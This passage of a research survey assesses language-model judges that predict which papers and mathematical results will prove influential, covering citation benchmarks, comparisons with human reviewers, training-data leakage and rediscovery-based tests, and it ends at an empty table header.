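The gap matters most in the test on ICLR review scores, where Scientific Judge reached 88.5%. Tong and colleagues removed papers on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average score in each year. The two papers in a typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that a judge trained on citations can separate papers reviewers clearly liked from papers they clearly disliked, but it gives little evidence of how well the judge would handle the borderline papers that take up most of a conference's discussion.

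Altmetric, the measure of online attention, combines mentions in news stories, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. The papers came from the same pool as the main test, and the scores in each pair differed by at least 96 points. Papers with many citations may also attract attention online, so the 86.3% could reflect the overlap between the two measures. Reporting how often the more cited paper in a pair also had more online attention would show how much the judge adds beyond that overlap.

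Training on computer science alone raised the 30B model's accuracy from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Training on all fields raised these figures further, to 81.2% and 89.7%, so some of what the judge learns seems specific to a field. Losing position bias would help in every field, so it could explain part of the improvement in fields the model had not trained on. Biology was harder, at 70.6%, even though the more cited paper in each pair had at least four times the citations of the other.

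Two further tests address the suspicion that the judge only recognizes famous research groups or popular topics:

- In 541 pairs, both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same subfield and quarter of the year.
- In 245 pairs, the papers have very similar embeddings as well as the same subfield and year, so they should concern similar topics.

Training raised the accuracy of the 4B and 30B models by 8.3 to 11.8 points across these tests, so author reputation and broad topic cannot explain the whole gain. But removing position bias would also raise scores here, so accuracy after training is better evidence than the improvement.

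### What the 2025 papers add

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge works on papers newer than its training pairs. They paired 2025 papers from the same month and subfield and counted their citations in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. Scientific Judge scored 83.1%, about the same as on older papers. In mathematics and the smaller fields, the minimum gap between paired papers was only 12 citations because too few pairs had a wider one.

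The test is weaker as a forecast than the dates suggest. The training papers appeared by the end of 2024, but their citation counts come from about December 2025. A paper from autumn 2024 that was cited heavily the following year could therefore teach the judge which topics became popular in 2025. The rule Li and Jacobson followed would have limited training to citations that existed before the first test paper appeared.

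The starting version of the 30B model came out at the end of July 2025, so the data used to train it could have included some of the 2025 papers. Tong and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 194 pairs from September to December. Accuracy on these was 81.4%, compared with 83.4% for January to July. With so few pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the data are consistent with either no decline or a moderate one.

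Results for older models are less encouraging. The trained 32B version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.5% on the main test but 73.9% on the 2025 papers, all of which appeared after Qwen2.5 was released. Its training data may have been too old to cover recent research, or may have included information about how the older papers were received. The two sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty.

### Adding human reviewers

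Tong and colleagues compare Scientific Judge only with other language models. Their results therefore don't show whether a researcher reading the same abstracts would do better, or whether a simple formula would do nearly as well. Huang and Zhou include human reviewers, as do Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *ReviewGuard* and Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) in *Pre-review to Peer review*.

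The table begins with Huang and Zhou's sample from ICLR 2025, followed by the rejected papers that Rasool and colleagues studied, and then two results from Akella and colleagues.

| Papers | Measure | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 papers from ICLR 2025 | Correlation with citations | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| The 74 accepted papers among them | Correlation with citations | 0.43 | 0.33 |
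| The 34 rejected papers among them | Correlation with citations | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 highly cited papers that a conference had rejected | Correlation with citations | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Reviewed papers with known outcomes | Correlation with five-year citations | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Reviewed papers, some in the top 1% of their field by citations | AUC for finding the top 1% | 0.573 | 0.600 |

Reviewers clearly beat the model in one study and lose to it in the others. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the papers.

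### Reviewers on a wide range of papers

Huang and Zhou tested several ways of using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, giving it only titles and abstracts. Scoring papers one at a time gave a correlation of 0.24 with citations. Comparing them in pairs and ranking them with Elo gave 0.31. Scoring five papers together worked best and gave the 0.38 in the table.

The reviewers' 0.57 is high partly because the sample contains unusually many very good and very bad papers. Huang and Zhou drew up to 30 papers from each level of review score, whereas most submissions have scores near the middle. A wider range raises a correlation. If *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the ordinary pool divided by that in the sample, the expected correlation in the ordinary pool is

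r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

The paper's reliability figures imply that *u* is about 0.53, which would bring the reviewers' 0.57 down to roughly 0.35.

Acceptance may also attract citations, because a conference gives a paper visibility. Looking at accepted and rejected papers separately removes most of this effect, and the reviewers' correlation stays at 0.43 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones. As Huang and Zhou point out, Tran and colleagues (2020) found much weaker correlations at ICLR 2020, with 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. The newer figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 0.22 to 0.60 for accepted papers and 0.08 to 0.66 for rejected ones. The sample contained no papers without citations.

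Among accepted papers, four of the five methods had correlations with citations between −0.08 and 0.10. These methods could separate likely acceptances from likely rejections but could not rank the accepted ones. Scoring papers in groups of five had a correlation of 0.33. The correlation was still 0.30 after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores, so this method may detect something the reviewers missed. They treat the result as a lead to test further, since it comes from one small sample.

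### ReviewGuard and highly cited rejected papers

ReviewGuard is a 7-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate the reviews of 16,861 papers. Rasool and colleagues then trained it on the citations of 5,567 accepted papers. For a paper with *c* citations, a rating *r* from 1 to 10 earned the reward

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|,

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper had more than 150 citations and the rating was at least 7.

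ReviewGuard rated 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The main results use the 1,000 most cited of these papers. In this group, ReviewGuard's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. But an editor cannot know in advance which rejected papers will be among the 1,000 most cited. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.612.

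Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. On a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard has a correlation of 0.79, which is too far above 0.612 to be chance. The reviewers' correlation of 0.492 is also puzzling. Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations, and the average review score was 5.32 in the most cited group and 5.06 in the least cited, with no steady trend between them. If the scores of individual papers had a standard deviation of one point, this pattern would imply a correlation of only about 0.05. The comparison with reviewers therefore needs checking against the underlying data.

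The study's baselines are useful because they show how much of the result needs a language model trained on citations:

| Method | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Year and conference | 0.31 |
| Authors' earlier record | 0.42 |
| Embedding of title and abstract | 0.49 |
| All the simple features combined | 0.53 |
| The same 7B model trained only on reviews | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 0.75 |
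| ReviewGuard | 0.78 |

The combined features did slightly better than the reported figure for reviewers, so beating reviewers is not enough to show that a judge understands a paper. About two thirds of ReviewGuard's lead over reviewers was present before it trained on citations. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched ReviewGuard using only titles and abstracts, though it may have had information about how some of the papers fared.

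ReviewGuard did somewhat worse on recent work. For 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, its correlation was 0.651, compared with 0.392 for reviewers. Those from 2025 had little time to collect citations before the count that December.

### Finding the most cited papers

Akella and colleagues tested whether review scores could identify "hit papers", those in the top 1% of their field by citations. Like Gu and Krenn with SciMuse, they measured success with AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 0.600, human reviewers 0.573 and Qwen3-Next, another open model, 0.526, so none of them was good at the task.

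The sample also puts reviewers at a disadvantage. Akella and colleagues describe three groups of papers: hits that reviewers rated highly, hits that they missed, and other papers that they rated highly. The sample leaves out papers that reviewers rated poorly and that never became hits, which are cases the reviewers got right. A fair comparison needs a random sample of all submissions. The model's small lead over reviewers therefore does not show that it would find more hits in practice.

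### Patent citations in biotechnology

Some research is influential outside academic papers. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict how often patents would cite a paper. They collected 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015, so each had at least ten years to receive patent citations. GPT-5-mini estimated each paper's impact after ten years on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged three estimates.

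Most papers receive no patent citations, so the researchers collected every patent-cited paper they could find but only 20,000 of the 463,573 papers without patent citations. When calculating the overall correlations, they gave each of these 20,000 papers a weight of 23.18. Without this weighting, the results would describe a collection in which patent citations were far more common than they really are.

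The correlation between estimates and patent citations ranged from 0.06 for papers classified under business to 0.49 for those in pharmacology. When Tao and colleagues averaged the estimates and the citations for each field, the correlation across fields was 0.895. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual papers, and a judge can do well on field averages by giving higher estimates to papers in fields that produce patents. That would not help to choose between two pharmacology papers in a search.

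The estimates were nevertheless useful for making a shortlist. Papers in the top third of the score range were 10.6 times as likely as random papers to be in the top third of the range for patent impact. But if 1% of all papers had patent impact that high, about nine in ten shortlisted papers would not. The model also ranked papers less well within the highest of 20 score bands. The prompt included the authors and funding, so the model may have used clues unrelated to the research.

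### Why one judge can have very different results

The studies report different measures. Under a normal approximation, the reviewers' correlation of 0.43 with citations among accepted papers corresponds to choosing the more cited of two random papers about 64% of the time. On pairs at least one standard deviation apart, the figure would be about 73%. Scientific Judge's 82.7% was measured on pairs with a wide citation gap and under a stricter scoring rule, so comparing it directly with 64% would be misleading. Having researchers who don't know the papers judge SciJudgeBench pairs would give a proper comparison.

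Changing the definition of influence can also change the result. Li and Jacobson's network correlated at 0.62 with citation counts but at 0.47 with PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited. Akella and colleagues also used a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.21 with five-year citations and −0.21 with disruption, while human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14 and −0.09. Choosing papers by the model's scores would therefore favor work that builds on a field's existing research over work that redirects the field.

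Results also depend on whether the judge has to remove weak papers or rank strong ones. Most of Huang and Zhou's methods could help with the first task but failed at the second. An open-ended search needs both, because it involves discarding most candidates and then choosing which of the rest to develop. Researchers should test the judge separately on the candidates that remain.

If a search keeps everything above a fixed score, its judge also needs to be tested at that cutoff. ReviewGuard had the highest correlation in its study, but it gave a rating of 7 or more to only 20 of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations. Reviewers gave such a rating to 3. A search with that cutoff would have discarded more than 90% of the influential papers, even though the judge ranked papers fairly well. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would have saved 30 of them, but it would also have kept more papers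 that nobody went on to cite.

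## Checking whether the judge remembers outcomes or reads surface cues

A judge can do well on a retrospective test without assessing the papers' ideas. Its training data may include a paper along with its citation count, or later work that praises it. The judge may also have learned that certain topics, authors and phrasings attract citations. Remembering a paper's reception is leakage, and it is useless in an open-ended search, where new artifacts have no reception yet. Learned cues carry over to new artifacts, but a search that rewards them may fill up with fashionable topics and confident wording.

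Leakage can occur even if the model was never trained on the test paper. Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that it is enough for the training data to include text written after the prediction date. For example, a model trained on hundreds of 2024 papers that build on a 2021 method has learned that the method mattered.

### What remembering 30% of the pairs does to a score

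Suppose a judge remembers which paper gained more citations in 30% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 50% = 65%.

A judge with real but modest foresight could get the same score. Asking the model separately what it recalls about each pair, then splitting the results, shows the difference:

| Judge | Recognized pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
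| Remembers 30%, guesses the rest | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Modest foresight, no memory of outcomes | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Recognition checks make mistakes. Suppose a judge remembers the outcomes of 300 out of 1,000 pairs and guesses on the rest, and a check catches 80% of the remembered pairs but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The judge would score 89% on the 310 flagged pairs and 54% on the remaining 690. That 54% is more than two standard errors above chance, so a researcher could mistake it for a small real skill.

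Recognized pairs may also be easier to judge, because they tend to include famous papers with large citation leads. For comparison, people who do not know the outcomes, or an older model, should therefore judge both groups of pairs.

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tests a system that forecasts a monthly index of consumer confidence, and splits the results by whether the underlying language model could recall the month. The researchers counted a month as recalled if the model could estimate the index to within one point from undated inputs. Among the largest monthly changes, the system beat a forecast of no change by 1.63 points in months the model could not recall and by only 0.17 points in months it could. If memory had produced the accuracy, the gain should have been larger in the recalled months.

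### Whether memory of a paper predicts its citations

*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) proposes measuring a paper's impact by how well language models remember it. The study gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the title, authors, method and venue of each of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. A paper's score for one model is the share of questions answered correctly, with half credit for partial answers. Its overall score is the median across models.

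These scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with citations counted in May 2026. The correlation was positive for 15 of the 17 models and statistically significant for nine of those. It is weak enough that, under a normal approximation, choosing the better remembered of two random papers would identify the more cited one only about 55% of the time.

One possible explanation is that citations make a paper memorable, because the training data contains its citation count or many papers that cite it. Shen and colleagues argue against a simple version of this. Papers from 2024 had almost no citations when the models were trained, yet the correlation was higher for them (0.19) than for papers from 2023 (0.06). They conclude that memory reflects early exposure, such as discussion in blogs and news, which also leads to citations. Questions about authors best separated highly cited papers from others,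 which fits this account because well-known authors get more attention.

Only 134 of the papers are from 2024, and the difference between the two years is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The listed training cutoffs, the dates at which the models' training data ends, are also doubtful. Shen and colleagues give cutoffs between May and December 2024, but most of these match the months when the models were released. They list December 2024 for Llama-3.3-70B, whereas *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) lists December 2023. If the earlier date is right, that model could have read few of the 2024 papers, and its correlation of 0.15 for them would have to come mostly from something other than memory.

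A model that correctly identifies a paper's author may be making an educated guess, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model was trained on the paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed models a title and abstract and asked which of five researchers in the field was an author. Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing and 11% for graduate researchers. The test was meant to use only papers newer than the models, but Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and could have been trained on some of the 2024 papers.

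Even if Shen and colleagues are right about early exposure, that exposure would still be leakage in a retrospective test, because someone reading a paper on the day it appeared would not know how much discussion it would soon attract.

### Using papers newer than the model

The most direct way to keep the judge from remembering outcomes is to test it on papers published after its training data ends. But there are few such papers, and they have had little time to collect citations, as with Tong and colleagues' pairs from 2025.

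The stated cutoff is also unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the developer does not update the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

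A judge can be tested on new papers without waiting for citations if its answers are compared with something already available. Gangloff asked a judge which results in a mathematics paper its authors would mention in the introduction. On 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, the judge's AUC was 0.027 higher than on papers from 2010 to 2018. Gangloff attributes the gain to incomplete source files for the older papers. The judge cannot have succeeded on the new papers by remembering them, but this test measures what authors emphasize, not what later proved influential.

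Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is much less informative. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that all resolved after the models' cutoffs. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, because they knew more about the period just after their training ended. Many researchers would have read that difference as leakage.

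Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on earlier periods and 72.8% on later ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of −5.3 to 8.5 points. The periods also contained different numbers of papers, so the result does not show that the test was free of leakage.

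Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the judge with a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes:

estimated leakage = (judge's old score − judge's new score) − (second model's old score − second model's new score).

This works only if the two models' knowledge fades with time in the same way. A weak second model makes leakage look larger than it is.

### Why a little leakage matters

Zhang and Stadie also show why faint memory can distort a score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original, so the share of the squared error that disappears is

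1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

If a judge gives probabilities, moving its estimate halfway to the correct answer removes 75% of the squared error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%. For a judge that picks a paper without giving a probability, leaked information helps only when it changes the choice.

Researchers checked their methods by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents per question, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. In a test with papers, leaked outcomes would probably help a judge most with surprises, such as a rejected paper that became famous, and these are also the cases that make a judge look most perceptive.

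### Telling the judge to forget, hiding names and rewriting

Researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. It closed 48% of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models had probably seen and questions resolved after their training. Some of the rest may reflect the models' better general knowledge of the earlier period.

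The model's explanation is not enough to tell whether it obeyed. At least 98% of the explanations did not mention later events, yet the gap persisted. It was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for others (0.067). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter system that splits an explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known. This can catch leaked facts that the model states, but the model may not state everything that influenced its verdict.

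Researchers should hide authors and venues to remove obvious cues, but Gloire and Mitra's result shows that a title and abstract still contain clues to who wrote the paper. A paper's least published authors were about as easy to identify as its most published, so these clues are not limited to famous authors.

A model may find it harder to match a paraphrased abstract to stored text, but the method or result usually stays recognizable. As the formula above shows, even weak recall can help considerably.

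Zhang and Stadie use paraphrases differently, to detect leakage. They ask the same question in several wordings, average the forecasts and check whether the errors follow a pattern. Partial leakage moves forecasts toward the truth but not far enough, so events with high forecasts happen more often than predicted. The method can't detect a model that remembers the answer perfectly, because that model makes no errors. The method was also unstable on leading models, partly because overconfidence produces the opposite pattern.

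### Asking the model what it recalls

Economists call this kind of leakage in forecasts look-ahead bias. Gao and colleagues developed a test for it using stock prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

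They then asked the model to forecast returns from news headlines and fitted

return = a + b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall + b₃ × forecast × recall,

with further controls. A positive b₃ means that forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger, which is a sign of leakage. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecasts and returns was about 32% stronger. For forecasts of companies' investment it was about 12% stronger. After the model's cutoff, recall fell almost to zero and b₃ was no longer significant.

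A researcher testing a judge could give it two titles without abstracts and ask which paper has more citations, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Unlike a company's name and a date, a title reveals the topic, so the model may guess from that. Asking the same question about papers published after the model's release would show how often it guesses. If it rarely answers "unknown" for those papers, the question measures the use of cues as well as memory.

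The check also needs enough papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about 10 recent papers and found no reliable recall. It acknowledges that this test could miss memory of a paper's method or of a paraphrase. The sample is also small, so a model that recalled a quarter of all papers would still have about a 6% chance of recalling none of the 10.

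Dropping every pair the judge recognizes removes many of the most influential papers, so accuracy on the remaining pairs may fall simply because their citation counts are closer. Researchers should report accuracy for both recognized and unrecognized pairs and compare the citation gaps in each group.

### Models with dated training data

A model trained only on text from before a certain date cannot remember anything later. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. A modern model wrote the examples that taught them to follow instructions. To keep out later knowledge, it could use only common function words and words from a document of the right period.

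When older models with no access to later text were used to predict stock returns from headlines, an increase of one standard deviation in their signal corresponded to a return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. For the newest model, applied to the same headlines, the difference was 33.0 basis points. In a regression that included the older models' signals, the part of the newest model's signal that differed from theirs added 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Yan and colleagues attribute this added effect to look-ahead bias.

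These models are probably too weak to judge research. The 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. A comparable series with 4 billion parameters did no better. The models would mainly be useful for measuring leakage, by having an early and a late version judge the same papers, if at least one can do better than chance.

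### Recording predictions before the outcome

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard is to record forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them afterwards. For an interestingness judge, researchers would save the exact model, prompt, papers and verdicts, and fix the dates on which they will count citations. The drawback is that people may have stopped using the judge by the time five-year citation counts are available.

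Archived forecasts can help check later models for leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after, which suggests leakage, although only 60 questions fell before the cutoff.

Recording predictions also prevents the choice of test items from revealing the answers. If someone in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 and says the outcome is known, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. A set of rejected papers has a similar problem if it includes only those that another venue later published.

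Search results can leak later outcomes to a judge that looks up related work. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for earlier research could similarly favor papers that became famous later.

### Changing one cue at a time

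Tong and colleagues kept some cues constant by matching pairs by professor or topic. Another approach is to change a cue and see whether the prediction changes. Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM4Impact* with a system that predicts citations by combining a language model with data on authors, venues and references. For 20 computer science papers, they changed the authors, year, venue or highly cited references one at a time. Changing the venue affected predictions the most, and changing the authors affected them much less. A judge that relied on venue in this way would lose a major source of information when assessing a newly generated idea, which has no venue.

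They also altered the abstracts and recorded the average change in predicted five-year citations for two sizes of the system:

| Change to the abstract | 0.6B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | +15.7 | −1.3 |
| Keep only the first sentence | −118.6 | −48.3 |
| Replace it with generic text | −105.6 | −58.5 |
| Replace it with another paper's abstract | −94.3 | −35.4 |

The system uses the content of the abstract, but these changes do not show whether it responds to the quality of the idea or only to its topic. A better test would keep the topic and weaken the contribution, for example by replacing a general result with a trivial special case. Rewriting the original abstract in plainer language without changing its claims would test whether the system also responds to phrasing.

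Cao and colleagues used citation counts for neighboring papers only as they stood when each test paper appeared. However, their newest test papers are from 2018 to 2020, and the language models in their system were trained on later text. Cao and colleagues argue that the models cannot recall citation counts because, without further training, they predicted the counts less accurately than any other method. But a model can predict counts badly and still retain information about which papers did well. In the same setting, Qwen3.5-9B made the largest errors in predicting yearly citations, yet it had an AUC of 0.68 for predicting which papers would be cited in their first months. Recall or ordinary cues could explain that result, and testing the same model on papers published after its release would help to distinguish between them.

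## Using the later history of mathematical problems and theorems

Papers have citation counts, but the theorems, concepts and problems in them usually do not, so researchers need another measure of later influence to test an interestingness judge on them. They can check whether a program arrives at statements mathematicians already valued (rediscovery), count how many later proofs use a result (reuse), or record which results mathematicians name, list or cite (attention).

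### Programs with hand-written rules

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveys five programs that invented mathematical concepts or conjectures. The programs usually have to apply their rules for interestingness as soon as a concept appears, although its real interest may become clear only much later.

The program AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, started with 115 elementary concepts and 242 rules of thumb. Under one rule, a concept was dull if several attempts had turned up few examples of it. Another rule gave priority to concepts that AM had reached in more than one way. AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

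However, AM's user could steer it by naming a concept, which marked the concept as interesting. Of the 43 rules for assessing concepts, 33 based a concept's interest on the interest of something else, so the search then centered on the user's choice. If Lenat picked out division, AM became much more likely to reach prime numbers. This steering is a form of leakage, since the user already knows which concepts turned out to matter.

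Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposes inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). It keeps a new upper limit on a property only if the limit is tighter than all its earlier ones for at least one graph in its database. By 2000, more than 60 papers had investigated its conjectures. These papers are evidence of interest beyond the rediscovery of known results, but Fajtlowicz had removed conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to colleagues. The count therefore reflects his choices as well as Graffiti's filter, and it includes no comparison with conjectures that Graffiti rejected.

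HR, a program by Colton and colleagues, scores concepts by a weighted sum of measures such as novelty and simplicity, and the user sets the weights. In *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh report that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences accepted 17 of HR's sequences, but acceptance does not show that anyone later used them. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on open conjectures from the same encyclopedia. For 47% of these conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references.

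Hand-written rules can also rate the same fact in opposite ways. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate the even primes as interesting because it can conjecture that 2 is the only one, while another might rate them as dull because it can find only one example.

### Evolving a rule and scoring it by rediscovery

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, let a program search for the rule instead. In their environment, FERMAT, an agent builds new definitions and conjectures from existing ones and tries to prove the conjectures. An interestingness function, written in Python, scores the items found so far and guides what the agent does next.

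GPT-4o-mini is given some of the best functions so far and writes new ones. Each new function guides 16 runs. A run earns one point for every item it reaches on a list of known mathematics and nothing for anything else. The number theory list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 items about a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements.

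The table shows the average number of listed items per 60-second run. FunSearch is an existing method for evolving programs, and EvoAbstract adds a step that extracts reusable pieces from good functions.

| Source of the function | Number theory from zero and "next number" | Number theory from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
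| HR's preference for few construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 functions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 functions | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

In two of the three settings, evolution more than doubled the best score of any other method. But 24 items are only 13% of the number theory list. EvoAbstract's lead over FunSearch in the middle column is less than a third of a standard error, so we can't tell from it which method is better.

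The comparison favors the evolved functions because the same lists guided their evolution. A stricter test would be to evolve a function on part of a list and score it on the rest, or to evolve it in number theory and try it on finite fields.

HR's measures may also have been at a disadvantage. HR gives a concept a higher novelty score if fewer earlier concepts sort the examples in the same way, but the formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues print gives a higher score if more of them do. If their program used the formula as printed, the equally weighted score is probably too low.

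GPT-4o wrote formulas based on features such as the number of examples and never read the concepts themselves, so its results do not show how well it would do as a judge. Researchers could replace the formulas with a language-model judge and score it in the same way.

### Why rediscovery is circular

Counting rediscoveries rewards a judge for favoring what is already in textbooks. Suppose one judge leads a search to 20 textbook concepts and 80 useless ones, while another leads a search to 12 textbook concepts and 8 new ones that number theorists would want to study. The first judge scores 20 and the second scores 12, even though only the second led to new concepts worth studying.

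The score also ignores differences in importance within the canon, so the fact that every number divides itself can count as much as Goldbach's conjecture. To reduce both problems, researchers could weight the listed items by importance and ask mathematicians to rate a random sample of the unlisted items that the judge scored highly.

Gangloff tested a judge more directly by hiding real theorems among close variants. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions and generalizations of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and an automated prover confirmed every variant used in the test. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. But Qwen2.5-32B was both the study's main judge and the model that wrote the variants, so it may have been responding to its own phrasing.

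A formula based on computed features reached 62%, mostly because it measured how predictable each statement was from the text before it in the file, which people had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without this clue, the formula ranked the real theorem first in 33% of all groups, compared with 21% for random choice.

### Reuse in later proofs

In a library of computer-checked mathematics, a program can list exactly which earlier results each proof uses. Some discovery systems also treat a result as useful if it helps prove others. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) describes HipSpec, which combines generating auxiliary statements with proof by induction.

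A simple count of later uses favors basic facts. On a forum for users of the proof language Lean (Lean prover community, 2025), one user joked that the theorem n + 0 = n would probably have an interestingness score of 0 and a usefulness score of infinity.

Gangloff also measured how much space a library saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed:

saving = (u − 1) × proof length − statement length,

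where *u* is the number of proofs that use the theorem, if there is at least one. A theorem with a proof of length 400 and a statement of length 20 saves 780 if three proofs use it. A trivial fact with a proof of length 2 and a statement of length 5 saves 1,993 if a thousand proofs use it. The formula gives credit for long proofs, but frequent use can still outweigh depth.

The theorems that are reused most therefore tend to differ from those that get the most attention. When Gangloff tried to identify the theorems that contributors to the library Mathlib list as main results, measures of later use had an AUC of 0.58. The language-model judge, which saw only the statement, had an AUC of 0.76, and a formula using features of the statement and proof had 0.78.

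Measures of later use identified Mathlib's main definitions better (AUC 0.68) than features known when the definition was written (0.61) or the judge (0.55). Once a definition's current use was known, those early features did not help forecast how often the library would use it later. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by what they make possible.

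Reuse counts depend on how contributors wrote the library and which fields it covers. An argument used in ten proofs is counted only if a contributor states it as a general lemma instead of repeating it each time. Mathlib mostly covers undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, so a lemma that matters mainly in a missing field will have few recorded uses.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing whether a result helps to prove others. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) proposes evaluating conjectures partly by whether their proofs, used as training data, help a system prove other theorems in the same field. A cheaper version would give an automated prover the result as a hint:

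usefulness = success rate with the hint − success rate without it.

Gangloff ran a similar experiment for another purpose. Hints of up to three lemmas from a theorem's real proof raised the prover's success rate from 13.2% to 22.8%. Usefulness measured this way depends less on how contributors organized the library and more on the prover, since a stronger prover might not need the hints. The researcher still has to choose which theorems are worth proving.

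### Attention from mathematicians

Gangloff also tested whether a judge can predict which theorems mathematicians will later list or cite. One test used Mathlib's lists of notable theorems as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025, and the judge had to predict which unlisted theorems people would add later. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89. But its top choices included Roth's theorem and others that were famous long before anyone added them to a list, so the test mainly measures knowledge of which theorems are already famous.

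A second test measures the influence of individual theorems and lemmas more directly. Gangloff searched later papers for citations of individual results, such as "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper. Of the results in 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results, later papers cited 8.5% by number. The table shows how well each kind of information separated cited results from uncited ones in the same paper.

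| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
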